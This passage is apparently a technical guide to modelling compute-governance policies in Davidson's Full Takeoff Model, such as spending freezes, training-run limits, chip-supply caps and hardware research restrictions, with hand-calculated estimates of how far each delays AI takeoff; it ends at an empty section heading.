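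In the model, hardware research has its own human labour and physical capital, and it also uses some of the world's AI systems. Labour and capital both grow at about 17% a year after wake-up, and capital grows faster once AI speeds up the wider economy. Slowing only the human labour leaves the physical capital and the AI researchers growing as before.

A cut in research spending changes form on its way through the model, because hardware quality depends on all the research ever done. Suppose annual spending has long grown at 5%, so that the accumulated total equals 20 years of spending at today's level. This year's research then adds 5% to the total, and with returns of 5.2, FLOP per dollar grows at 26%. Freezing annual spending makes little difference at first. Ten years later the total equals 30 years of spending, each year adds 3.3%, and FLOP per dollar grows at about 17%. Halving annual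 spending would instead lower hardware growth to 13% immediately. So a level cut in research spending starts out as a growth cut in hardware. (This is hand arithmetic, and it leaves out the model's penalty for doing research in parallel, which would soften the effect of halving the budget.)

Lowering the returns to research spending also takes effect immediately. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates these returns by dividing growth in FLOP per dollar by growth in cumulative research spending, which gives 7.1 for 1970–2008 and 4.3 for 2008–2018. The baseline figure of 5.2 comes from graphics processors in 2006–2022. If cumulative spending grows at 5%, replacing 5.2 with 4.3 lowers growth in FLOP per dollar from 26% to about 22%.

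The model also includes a physical limit on FLOP per dollar. As hardware approaches the limit, the returns to research fall towards zero, so progress slows well before it stops. Lowering the limit in the model could represent a legal ban on new manufacturing methods, which would leave engineers to refine the old ones.

The default adoption delay of one year averages the delays for chip designs that existing factories can make almost immediately and designs that need a new factory. The conservative value of 2.5 years is an estimate of how long it takes to build a new factory. After a chip is released in the simulation, it still takes months or years to produce enough chips to change the world's total compute.

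Extending the delay sets hardware back further when hardware is improving quickly. If hardware doubles in quality every three years, an extra year and a half of delay makes new chips about 30% worse than they would otherwise have been. If it doubles every 1.2 years, the median pace two years before full automation, they are about 58% worse. Both percentages are hand calculations that assume a constant pace of improvement.

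Any of these inputs can overstate the effect of a narrow policy. The model's hardware research budget, about $80 billion in 2022, covers the whole semiconductor industry, while research aimed specifically at AI chips was perhaps a few billion dollars. Halving the model's budget therefore simulates a restriction on all semiconductor research, which is much larger in dollars than a ban on designing better AI chips. The ban might still slow hardware progress more per dollar in the short run, because Davidson thinks AI-specific research matters more over short periods and broader research matters more over long ones.

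### Capped chip supply

The simulation calculates annual chip production and the accumulated stock of chips at each step, so a user can't enter a maximum for either. The simplest substitute is to restrict the growth of spending on compute. A hard cap requires changing the code so that each step uses the lower of the calculated production and the cap. Epoch AI warns in the repository that the code still needs cleaning up.

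Production and stock are easy to confuse because when production grows at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. Davidson uses a single figure for both in his simpler calculations, but the full simulation tracks them separately. He assumes that the world's stock of chips is about twice its annual production. He needed this assumption because Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had estimated only annual production for him.

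Suppose, then, that the world owns 200 chips, will make 100 in the coming year and scraps a quarter of its stock each year. If production grows by 25% a year, which is the same as a continuous 22%, the stock also grows by 25%. The scrapping rate is an illustration chosen to make the numbers fit together, not a published setting. The table shows the stock under three policies, again calculated by hand:

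| Years from now | Production grows 25% a year | Production frozen at 100 | Production cut to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 200 |
| 2 | 313 | 288 | 200 |
| 5 | 610 | 353 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,863 | 389 | 200 |

Freezing production changes nothing in the first year, because factories make the same 100 chips they would have made anyway. The stock keeps growing for years towards a limit of 400, where the quarter of chips scrapped each year equals the 100 added. The world would have to halve production to stop this growth immediately. If chips never wore out, production frozen at 100 chips a year would bring the stock to 1,200 after ten years.

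Most of the model depends on the stock of chips, since developers train and run AI on all existing chips, not only the newest ones. Entering a production freeze as a freeze in total compute overstates the restriction, especially in its early years. A policy that switched off existing chips would instead cut the level of the stock.

The modeller also has to choose what a cap counts. If factories make the same number of chips every year but FLOP per chip doubles every three years, the computing power of the stock will eventually grow by about 26% a year. A cap on the total FLOP that new chips can perform would be much stricter, because factories would have to make fewer chips each time the design improved.

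A limit expressed as a percentage of "all chips" could also mean very different amounts of compute, depending on which types of chip are counted. The model's central case counts only discrete graphics processors, which make up about a tenth of the world's compute when phones and other weaker devices are included.

### Limits on single training runs

The training share connects most directly to a policy. Davidson's ceiling of 10% could come from a run that uses 30% of the world's compute for four months, since a third of a year at 30% is 10% of the year's total. Limiting such runs to two months would lower the ceiling to 5%, and limiting them to 3% of the world's compute for four months would lower it to 1%.

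Lowering the ceiling on the share has a much larger effect than slowing the share's growth toward it. In the model's median case, developers in 2030 can still raise the share by about 1 OOM. They do so in about two years at a growth rate of 110%, and in about four at 55%, after which the share is the same in both cases. A ceiling of 1% would remove that OOM permanently.

Governments are more likely to set a limit in FLOP than as a share of the world's compute, and the two kinds of limit soon diverge. Soon after wake-up, the number of chips grows at about 22% a year and FLOP per chip at about 25%, so a run that uses a constant share of the world's compute grows at about 47%. To keep the largest run at a fixed number of FLOP, the share would have to shrink at the same rate. Even then, better algorithms would raise the run's effective compute at about 31% a year, or 1 OOM every seven and a half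 years, before counting any research by AI. A treaty meant to hold AI capabilities constant would therefore have to keep lowering its FLOP limit.

A training limit differs from a supply cap of the same size because developers can still put chips they can't use for one big run to other work. The number of AI researchers and algorithm experiments can therefore keep growing.

### Ceilings already in the baseline

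The baseline has limits of its own. A cap above one of them changes nothing, so it is worth knowing where they are:

| Quantity | Ceiling in the baseline |
|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 10% of world output |
| Training share | about 10% of the world's compute |
| Largest training run | about 1% of world output |
| Hardware research | 1% of world output in Davidson's summary, 3% in the full report |
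| Compute for AIs doing software research | about 20% of the world's compute in the summary, about 10% in the full report |

The limit on spending comes from a comparison with wages. Workers receive about 60% of world income, and if AI replaced human brains, the world might spend a similar amount on chips. Davidson lowers this share to 10% to allow for other costs and for the chance that AI labour is cheaper than human labour, though one leftover passage in the full report still has 30%. Multiplying the 10% by the 10% training share gives the limit of 1% of world output on a single run, or about $1 trillion today. Bio Anchors ends the rapid growth of spending at about $200 billion a run.

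A cap well below these ceilings may also do nothing, because the best-guess run usually ends before spending reaches the cap. The AI chip market was $20 billion in 2022, about 0.02% of world output. Even if its share of output grew at 19% a year from then on, without waiting for wake-up, it would reach only about 1.3% by 2044. A law that capped compute spending at 5% of world output, half the baseline's ceiling, would therefore have no effect on the result. Hardware research starts at about 0.08% of output. If its share grows at 1% a year until 2034 and at 14% after that, it reaches about 0.4% by 2044, so a cap of 0.5% wouldn't bind either. Both estimates were calculated by hand. Baselines with faster growth could reach the ceilings sooner, unless they also end sooner.

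The training share is the exception because it reaches its ceiling a few years after wake-up in the best-guess simulation. Even a small reduction in that ceiling therefore makes the largest training runs smaller.

### Common mistakes

Many of the investment inputs have one value before wake-up and another after it. Hardware research grows at about 4% before wake-up and 17% after, and the human labour in software research at about 20% and then 25%. Simulating a restriction that starts now requires changing both values. Lowering only the second would leave the first 12 years of the best-guess run unchanged, because wake-up comes around 2034. The model switches between the values only at wake-up, so simulating a restriction that starts or ends on a particular date requires changing the code.

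Another mistake is to treat a fixed share of world output as a fixed budget. As AI automates more of the economy, output grows faster, and the same share buys more chips. If output growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in compute spending rises by the same four percentage points. Davidson's Monte Carlo results show how large this effect can become:

| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of world output |
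|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years |

In the baseline, spending on compute doubles about every three years after wake-up. If a restriction froze that spending as a share of output, it would still double every 2.4 years at the pace in the table two years before full automation, which is faster than the growth the freeze was meant to prevent. This probably overstates the problem. Davidson considers these growth rates too high because the model has no delays in putting AI to use. A restriction that slows automation would also slow economic growth. But a real limit in dollars would require the share to fall as output rises, which a constant growth rate can't reproduce.

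The model also treats the world as one economy. Suppose a country responsible for 60% of spending on compute halves its purchases. Entering this as a global halving gives a loss of 0.30 OOMs, but the world's purchases would fall by only 30%, or 0.15 OOMs, even if nobody else bought the unwanted chips. If other countries bought half of those chips, the loss would be 0.07 OOMs. If factories are the bottleneck, as Davidson expects after wake-up, other countries might well buy all of them, and there would be no global loss to enter.

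National limits on training runs have a similar problem, because the model follows only the largest run in the world. Suppose the country with the largest run bans large runs, and the largest run abroad is a third the size. The world's largest run shrinks by about 0.5 OOMs at first, and foreign developers can then make up the difference by using more chips. To represent this, the user would have to estimate how quickly that would happen and enter a temporary level cut, which the standard inputs don't allow.

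## Lower spending on compute

A spending limit could restrict growth in world spending on chips, growth in the training share, or both. Chip spending grows slowly but can keep growing for decades, while the training share grows quickly and stops after a few years. The delay therefore depends heavily on which one the limit restricts and when it starts.

### How fast spending could grow

Davidson's growth rate of 22% for world spending describes how fast factories could expand. Someone who wanted $100 billion of AI chips in 2022 simply couldn't have bought them, because Nvidia, the dominant supplier, was selling only about $10 billion of data-centre hardware a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses four rough comparisons, all given here as continuous growth rates:

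| Comparison | Growth per year | Range Davidson drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% in 2012–20, 18% in 2018–20 | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% in 2011–21, 29% in 2019–21 | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

The 22% is the average of the midpoints of the last three ranges. He left out semiconductor revenue because weak demand had limited it. Including it would lower the average to about 19% (calculated by hand).

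Each of the other three may be too high. TSMC could take customers and engineers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do. Its workforce grew by only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring. Wartime governments got much of their extra munitions by refitting existing factories, but advanced chips need purpose-built ones. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and to assume that the number of factories doubles in that time is to assume that every existing factory can help set up another. On the other hand, Davidson expects demand after wake-up to be far stronger than anything TSMC had seen.

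He has less evidence for the growth of the training share. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, or about 210% a year. He subtracts 30% for cheaper compute and 30% for higher world spending, and attributes the remaining 150% to growth in the share. He expects slower growth after wake-up because spreading one run over many more chips is a hard engineering problem. His "wild guess" is that the share will rise tenfold every two years, though he can imagine it rising a hundredfold in one year or tenfold in four years.

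He estimated the room for growth in 2022 at 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He expected spending on the largest run to grow 400-fold by 2030, from about $10 million to $4 billion, while global spending on graphics processors grew only fivefold. That would use up about 2 OOMs, leaving 1 or 2.

Investors in the model don't weigh costs against returns, so it can't predict how they would respond to a tax. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI and the economy, includes adjustment costs that make it expensive to build up compute quickly. But under its default settings, 20% of world output immediately goes to AI, which Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* lists among GATE's unrealistic predictions. If investors wanted to spend even a fraction of that on compute, factories would limit how fast compute could grow, as Davidson assumes.

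### Published results

Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors comes closest to a published measurement of the effect of slower spending. In Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast, spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US output, or about $200 billion, and then grows at 3% a year. In the Full Takeoff Model, it grows much faster for a few years after wake-up, and then doubles about every three years. The roughly two years that Davidson attributes to this difference can also be read as the delay from slowing the model's spending to Cotra's path.

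Davidson's two-year estimate is approximate because extra spending saves more time when everything else is improving slowly. Suppose the largest training run is the same size in both models at wake-up in 2034. By 2044, spending on it has grown by about 2.0 OOMs in the Full Takeoff Model and 1.2 in Bio Anchors. If the best-guess simulation lost that difference near its end, at its average takeoff speed of 0.8 OOMs a year, the delay would be about a year. Adding the faster spending growth to Bio Anchors would bring its date of 2050 forward by three to four years, because progress there is slower and spending nearly stops growing after about 2044. Both figures are hand calculations, and Davidson's estimate lies between them.

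The two models also differ in how quickly compute gets cheaper. Cotra assumes FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, while Davidson assumes it doubles every three years at first, then faster as research budgets grow. Algorithms improve at nearly the same rate in both models until AI starts doing the research. The six years Davidson attributes to automation include the effect of extra chip spending from faster economic growth.

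Two years is probably too low an estimate for a true freeze on world spending, because spending in Bio Anchors still grows at 28% a year for most of the period. Spending in Bio Anchors also pays only for larger training runs, whereas chips in the Full Takeoff Model are also used to run AI researchers and test new algorithms.

The *Takeoff speeds report* also includes a run with conservative values for spending growth and the other inputs, at a middling level of difficulty:

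| Inputs | Takeoff with AI automation | Takeoff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

(Davidson's summary gives about 12 years, not 14, for the best-guess run without automation.) The conservative run gives at best an upper limit on the effect of slower spending growth, because it also widens the effective FLOP gap and makes research less productive. Spending growth probably accounts for little of the extra 22 years. When Davidson varied the inputs one at a time, the seven that mattered most for takeoff speed included the training requirement, the gap and the returns to software research, but not the growth of spending. The ranking doesn't cover delays to the 20% milestone.

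### Freezing world spending during takeoff

Suppose the world stops increasing its spending on compute on the day AI reaches the 20% milestone, and developers can still raise the training share by 1 OOM. Without AI automation, the remaining 3 OOMs of the gap take 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. Growth of 22% in world spending supplies about 0.1 of that speed, so a freeze lowers it to 0.3:

(4 − 1) / 0.3 = 10 years

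The freeze therefore adds 2.5 years. Milder limits add less. The following figures, like all the others in the rest of this section unless labelled as published, are hand arithmetic and not runs of the model:

| Growth of world spending | Speed once the share stops rising | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.48 OOMs a year | 6.3 years |
| 22% (baseline) | 0.40 | 7.5 years |
| 10% | 0.35 | 8.6 years |
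| 0% | 0.30 | 10 years |

The rise in the share closes part of the gap, and a freeze makes the rest take a third longer to close, whatever its size. Takeoff lengthens from 2.5 years to 3.3 with a gap of 2 OOMs, and from 17.5 years to 23.3 with a gap of 8 OOMs.

Davidson published a similar calculation for Bio Anchors. Effective compute initially grows by 0.36 OOMs a year, and at that rate it would cross a 4-OOM gap in 11 years. Once spending growth falls from 28% to 3%, which is close to a freeze on spending, effective compute grows by 0.26 OOMs a year and takes 15 years to cross the same gap, about four years longer.

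The 10-year figure assumes that the world's stock of chips stops growing immediately. If the world instead held its yearly chip purchases constant, as in the earlier example of a production freeze, takeoff would last about nine years.

AI automation makes the delay much shorter. In the baseline from Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, spending supplies 0.3 of the 1.3 OOMs a year. Removing the whole spending term gives

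3.5 / (1.3 − 0.3) = 3.5 years

instead of 2.7, a delay of about ten months. But this is a stricter limit than the freeze in the first calculation, because the 0.3 covers all growth in spending on the largest run, including growth in the training share. If world spending supplies 0.1 of the 0.3, freezing it alone gives a takeoff of 2.9 years. Its contribution could be as high as 0.2 near the end, when a booming economy has more to spend on chips, and removing that much gives 3.2 years.

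These calculations hold software progress at 0.8 OOMs a year, which understates the delay. Suppose AI does half of all software research. A freeze takes 22 percentage points off the growth of the compute that runs these AIs, and so 11 points off the growth of research. With returns of 1.25, software then grows about 14 points more slowly. Slower software growth reduces effective compute, which slows research further. If this feedback ran its full course, software growth would fall by about 37 points, or 0.16 OOMs a year. Subtracting both this and the 0.1 OOMs a year lost from world spending gives a takeoff of about 3.3 years. The transition would probably end before the feedback had run its full course, but the calculation also ignores the loss of some AI workers in hardware research.

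The later re-run of the model provides a rough check on the hand arithmetic. In the re-run, raising the growth of chip spending from 19% to 40% shortened takeoff by about four months. The hand arithmetic gives two months at the slides' speed and six months at the best-guess run's average speed, so it gets the size of the effect about right, at least for an increase in spending. It also suggests that a freeze on world spending that begins at the 20% milestone would lengthen takeoff by months rather than years.

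### Early and late limits

If effective compute grows at v OOMs a year and a limit removes s of that growth, each remaining OOM takes longer by

1 / (v − s) − 1 / v years

In the decade before Davidson's talk, v was about 1 OOM per year, and growth in spending on the largest run supplied half of it. Without that growth, each OOM would have taken two years instead of one. During takeoff with automation, v is 1.3 and s is 0.3, so stopping spending growth adds only about 0.23 years, or 12 weeks, per OOM. Limiting spending early therefore causes more than four times as much delay per OOM.

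The next table uses these speeds to estimate the delay if spending on the largest run stops growing at different times and stays frozen until full automation:

| Start of the freeze | Delay to the 20% milestone | Added takeoff length | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOMs before the milestone | 5 years | 0.8 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 OOMs before | 3 years | 0.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 OOM before | 1 year | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
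| At the milestone | none | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Halfway across the gap | none | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |

Most of the delay from an early freeze comes before the 20% milestone, when AI does little of the research and money matters most. If AI can already do 20% of cognitive tasks, only the last two rows apply.

The delay in the first row is close to the longest that a freeze could cause. It assumes that without the freeze, spending on the largest run would have grown by another 2.5 OOMs before the milestone. Most of that growth would have to come from a rising training share, which probably had only 1 or 2 OOMs left to rise in 2025. Once the share reaches its ceiling, progress slows even without a freeze, so the freeze causes less delay.

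The delay from freezing world spending alone depends on when the freeze is in force. While the share is still rising quickly, growth in world spending contributes perhaps 0.1 OOMs to total growth of 1 OOM a year, so freezing it adds only about six weeks per OOM. After the share stops rising, and before AI does much of the research, total growth is about 0.4 OOMs a year, and the same freeze adds ten months per OOM. A limit on world spending therefore causes the longest delay if it is in force after developers run out of chips to reallocate and before AI takes over much of the research. In some baselines that period may be very short or may not exist.

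All these figures assume that the limit stays in place, since developers could make up some of the lost ground after a temporary one.

### Limiting the largest run

A government could also leave total spending alone and stop developers from using a larger share of the world's chips in a single run. If the share stops rising at the start of takeoff, all 4 OOMs have to come from growth in world spending, hardware and software. Without automation, that takes

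4 / 0.4 = 10 years

This matches the result for the freeze on world spending only by coincidence. The limit on the share removes 1 OOM that developers would have gained within a few years, while the freeze removes 0.1 OOMs a year for ten years.

The delay depends on how much further the share could have risen without the limit. If it could have risen by two orders of magnitude, takeoff would last five years without the limit and ten years with it. If developers have already reached the ceiling, takeoff would last ten years either way, so the limit would add no delay. Each year in which developers raise the share therefore shortens the delay that a later limit of this kind could cause.

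Stricter limits are possible. Regulators could fix the largest run in dollars, which leaves only hardware and software to improve, or fix it in FLOP, which leaves only software. The following table compares the limits, using a gap of 4 OOMs without automation and 3.5 with it, and assuming that the training share supplies 0.2 of the 0.3 OOMs a year from spending:

| Limit throughout takeoff | Takeoff without automation | Takeoff with automation |
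|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 years | 2.7 years |
| World spending frozen | 10 years | 2.9 years |
| Training share frozen | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| Largest run fixed in dollars | 13 years | 3.5 years |
| Largest run fixed in FLOP | about 30 years | 4.4 years |

Automation changes the last row most, because AI researchers could improve algorithms much faster than people can. The 4.4-year figure is still probably too low, because smaller training runs produce AI that can do fewer research tasks. Software would therefore improve by less than 0.8 OOMs a year, at least early on.

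Limiting the share matters most in the fastest takeoff scenarios. In one that Davidson describes, a single developer buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times more compute than any before it. If the gap were only 2 OOMs, that purchase plus ordinary progress would take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them in about ten months. With the share frozen and no automation, crossing the same gap would take five years. This leap is possible only if the share is still low when takeoff begins, so it has become less likely as developers have scaled up their training runs.

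Running a smaller model for longer on each task would offset part of any of these training limits. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this kind of trade-off could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, or possibly more. A reduction of 1 OOM would cancel the 2.5-year delay from freezing the share, but only if developers wouldn't have used the technique without the limit. If they would have used it anyway, full automation would also come earlier in the baseline, and the limit would still leave them a full OOM behind it.

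## Slower hardware progress

Even if spending were frozen, training runs would keep growing because each new generation of chips does more computation per dollar. A government could also try to slow that improvement. In the Full Takeoff Model, restricting research funding has little effect at first but a much larger one a decade later. The shortfalls and delays in this section come from hand calculations rather than runs of the model.

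### From research money to better chips

Davidson's rule for hardware has one main parameter, the returns to research, written r:

g(FLOP per dollar) = r × g(cumulative research spending)

His best guess for hardware is an r of 5.2, which means that progress gets harder slowly. Each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before. For software, where r is 1.25, each doubling takes 74% more.

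These are the growth rates behind the estimates of r in the *Takeoff speeds report*:

| | 1970–2008 | 2008–2018 | Graphics processors, 2006–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of FLOP per dollar | 61% | 23% | 28% |
| Growth of cumulative research | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Returns (r) | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Between the first two periods, hardware progress slowed by more than 60%. About half of the slowdown came from slower growth in research and half from lower returns, so both have fallen substantially in the past without any policy meant to reduce them.

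The lag comes from the word "cumulative". If past research equals 20 years of current spending, as in the earlier example, and annual spending then starts growing at 17%, after t years the total grows at

e^(0.17t) / (20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) / 0.17)

| Years after the jump | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 26% | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 7.0% | 36% | 1.9 years |
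| 5 | 8.4% | 44% | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 10.5% | 55% | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 11.8% | 61% | 1.1 years |
| 20 | 15.7% | 82% | 0.8 years |

The formula passes 10% after a little over seven years, close to the roughly eight that Davidson reports. Even after 20 years, FLOP per dollar hasn't quite reached the 88% growth that 17% would eventually produce. The full model also includes a penalty for research done in parallel, which lengthens the lag, because twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress in a year.

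AI researchers make it shorter. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, the report gives the yearly input to hardware research as

research input = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1−f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

where K is physical capital such as laboratories and test equipment, and L, C and f stand for human researchers, AI researchers' compute and the automated fraction of tasks, as in the software equation. Capital keeps its weight of 0.3 however capable AI becomes, since someone still has to make and test real chips.

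A limit on research budgets becomes less effective as AI automates more of the research. Suppose effective compute is growing at 100% a year and a government cuts the growth of capital and labour from 17% to 5%. If AI does none of the research, the growth of research input also falls from 17% to 5%. If AI does a fifth of it, growth falls from 29% to 18%, and if AI does half, from 46% to 38%. To stay effective, the limit would have to cover the compute that runs AI researchers as well as budgets for people and laboratories.

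### Less money, lower returns or a longer wait

The next table shows how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) FLOP per dollar would fall behind the baseline path under each kind of restriction. In this calculation, the restriction starts at wake-up, when research spending would otherwise begin growing at 17%, and AI researchers are left out.

| Restriction | Shortfall after 5 years | Shortfall after 10 years |
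|---|---|---|
| Research spending grows at 8% | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Research spending keeps growing at 5% | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Annual research spending frozen | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Returns of 4.3 instead of 5.2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Wait from design to release of 2.5 years instead of 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| FLOP per dollar frozen | 0.75 | 1.90 |

Freezing the research budget for ten years has only about half the effect of freezing the chips, because research continues worldwide at the old rate. Of the three conservative values, the longer wait has the largest effect in the first five years, and slower growth in research funding has the largest effect after ten.

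Davidson's 17% growth rate comes from loose historical comparisons, which also help in judging how much of the research money a policy could remove. American defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. From 2016 to 2021, research spending rose by 19% a year at the chip designer Nvidia, 17% at ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and 4–5% at the chip manufacturer TSMC. Most other research fields have grown by 2–10% a year.

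Governments might keep growth nearer 8% than 17% just by declining to fund a Cold War-style crash programme. Holding growth at zero would be much harder, because a ban would have to withstand the financial incentive to improve hardware in every country with a chip industry. Davidson points out that anyone about to spend $1 trillion on compute for a training run could justify spending $500 billion on research that doubled FLOP per dollar.

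Returns are a less promising target. They measure how much progress a given amount of research produces, which depends mostly on physics and on how many easy discoveries remain. Restrictions on scientific collaboration might lower returns, but it is hard to say by how much.

Policy can't change the physical limit on FLOP per dollar, but a user who expects chips to reach it sooner can lower the limit in the model. A lower limit would barely affect hardware progress at first but would slow it increasingly later. Davidson didn't investigate how much further the current kind of chip can improve, and he notes that progress might be faster with whatever replaces it. *GATE* also has adjustable hardware limits and research returns, so a user could check whether the result holds in a second model.

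A longer wait between design and production delays all later hardware improvements. If the wait rises from one year to two and a half, the chips on sale stop improving for 18 months and then improve at their earlier pace. The wait is probably the easiest of the three for a policy to change, because governments already decide who may build a chip factory and who may import the machines for it. These controls would not affect improved designs that existing factories can make. They would work best when hardware was improving quickly, since the makers of chipmaking machines might then need new factories too.

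The wait for better chips matters more once AIs do most of the research, because better chips then run more AI researchers, who design better chips. In the simplified equation, this loop speeds up by itself if 0.7 × r is above 1, where r is the returns to hardware research. The best guess for r is 5.2, which gives 3.6. Lowering r to 4.3 still gives 3.0, and a restriction would have to remove more than 70% of the returns to stop the acceleration. But Davidson expects the time it takes to manufacture new chips to slow this loop even if the returns stay high.

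The published sensitivity results suggest that none of these inputs has much effect on takeoff length. None of the seven most important inputs in Davidson's ranking applies only to hardware. The penalty for parallel research ranks third and a parameter for how much the remaining human tasks hold back research ranks sixth, but both also apply to software. Epoch AI calls the analysis behind the ranking "superficial", and the ranking gives no dates. A user can run the one-input comparison on each hardware input to get both the date of full automation and the takeoff length.

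In the best-guess run, full automation comes about ten years after wake-up, and takeoff speed averages 0.8 OOMs a year. By a rough hand calculation at that speed, the ten-year shortfalls in the table would delay full automation by about nine months for research spending growing at 8%, five months for lower returns and six months for the longer wait. These estimates may be too low because they assume that the shortfalls don't slow AI's own contribution to research. The research spending estimate also has an error in the other direction, because AI researchers would replace some of the missing people.

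### Freezing FLOP per dollar

Stopping hardware progress altogether gives an upper limit on what restrictions of this kind can achieve. Without AI automation, hardware supplies about 0.165 of the 0.4 OOMs a year at which developers cross 3 of the gap's 4 OOMs. If FLOP per dollar stops improving on the day AI reaches the 20% milestone, takeoff lasts

3 / (0.4 − 0.165) = 12.8 years

instead of 7.5. The extra 5.3 years are more than double the 2.5 years from freezing world spending.

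The hardware figure depends on when takeoff begins. In the lag formula, FLOP per dollar gains about 1.27 OOMs in the first 7.5 years after wake-up, or 0.17 a year, which fits a takeoff that starts at wake-up. In the best-guess run, the 20% milestone comes about five years after wake-up, when hardware is already improving faster. Starting the calculation at that milestone shortens the unrestricted takeoff to a little over six years. Under the freeze, takeoff still takes 12.8 years, so the freeze lengthens takeoff by about six and a half years.

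With automation, the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give hardware 0.2 of the 1.3 OOMs a year:

3.5 / (1.3 − 0.2) = 3.2 years

instead of 2.7.

| | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware's share of growth | 41% | 15% |
| Takeoff with no freeze | 7.5 years | 2.7 years |
| Takeoff with FLOP per dollar frozen | 12.8 years | 3.2 years |
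| Added by the freeze | 5.3 years | 0.5 years |

The delay shrinks because AI researchers speed up software far more than hardware. A hardware freeze removes only 0.2 OOMs a year and leaves the 0.8 from better algorithms, which run on existing chips.

Half a year is probably too low, because worse chips also run fewer AI researchers. Hardware growth of 0.2 OOMs a year is a continuous growth rate of about 46%. If AI does half of all software research, losing that growth lowers research growth by 23 percentage points and software growth by 29. Takeoff then lasts about 3.6 years. If slower software growth then slowed research further, and this feedback ran its full course, takeoff would last about 4.6 years. The transition would probably end before the feedback finished, so the freeze would likely add six months to two years. Software researchers would also have less compute for experiments,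 which could add to the delay.

A ban on new designs would take effect more slowly than this arithmetic implies. Designs already in the pipeline would still reach the market, and users would keep replacing old chips with better ones. In the earlier example, where factories add half the existing stock each year and a quarter of the stock is scrapped, the average chip in use would improve by about a third after designs stopped improving. This improvement and one year of designs in the pipeline would together add about 0.24 OOMs, which would shorten the 12.8 years by about one year.

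The timing of a freeze matters in much the same way as it does for world spending. In the decade before Davidson's talk, hardware supplied only 0.1 of the 1 OOM a year, so a freeze would have added about six weeks per OOM. Once the training share stops rising, and before AI does much of the research, the cost rises to 21 months per OOM. During a takeoff with automation it falls back to about seven weeks, before counting the loss of AI researchers. (Freezing spending at the same time would come close to a cap on the world's chips.)

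### Price-performance since 2022

Recent estimates suggest that the price-performance of AI chips improves about 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, or 26–34% in continuous terms. In Davidson's model, this growth starts near the bottom of that range and then slows. Annual research spending grows at only 4% before wake-up, so growth in cumulative spending falls towards 4%, and growth in FLOP per dollar falls towards 21%, or about 1.23-fold a year.

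The slowdown doesn't seem to have happened, possibly because the model's research budget covers all semiconductors. Davidson thought research on AI chips alone had probably been growing faster, in which case his forecast would be too low in the short run.

Another explanation is that the surge in research has already begun. In the re-run in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, hardware research grows at nearly its post-wake-up pace from the start. If spending growth jumped from 5% to 17% in 2023, the lag formula would put improvement in 2026 at about 1.44-fold a year, compared with 1.30-fold without the jump. The measured range spans most of that gap, so price-performance data can't yet show whether the jump happened. The gap will be easier to see around 2031, when the formula gives 1.73-fold with the jump.

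The model leaves out changes in chip sellers' profit margins, which complicates the comparison. If demand pushes up margins, measured price-performance improves more slowly even though engineers are making the same progress. A tax on chips would have the same effect. Anyone calibrating the hardware inputs to market prices could therefore mistake higher margins or taxes for slower hardware research.

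The wait for hardware may also be getting longer without any restriction. An extrapolation in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute, which delays one projected giant cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. This lead time is the time needed to build up compute, which is broader than the model's wait between design and release. Epoch AI also expects that labs could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their stock for training.

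A growing wait before new designs reach the market would slow hardware progress more than the model's fixed wait does. If the wait lengthened by a year every five years, only four years' worth of new designs would reach the market in each five, and hardware in use would improve a fifth more slowly for as long as the wait kept growing. The standard input is a single number, so a user could only approximate a growing wait by choosing a long one from the start.

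Hardware progress accounts for a small part of recent growth in effective compute. Effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year, or 1.08 OOMs, and price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year contributes 0.15 OOMs of that. If FLOP per dollar stopped improving while the other sources of growth continued at their recent rates, each OOM would take a little under eight weeks longer, adding about seven months over a gap of 4 OOMs. The delay would be longer if spending growth slowed first, because hardware would then account for a larger share of the remaining growth.

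## Capped chip supply

A cap on the world's physical compute stops growth in both the number of chips and their quality. Developers can then increase the effective compute of a training run only by using more of the existing chips or improving the software. The calculations here assume a policy that holds the total computing power of all chips constant. This is stricter than freezing chip production at its current rate, which would let the stock keep growing for years. Results not labelled as published were calculated by hand.

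### What software can do alone

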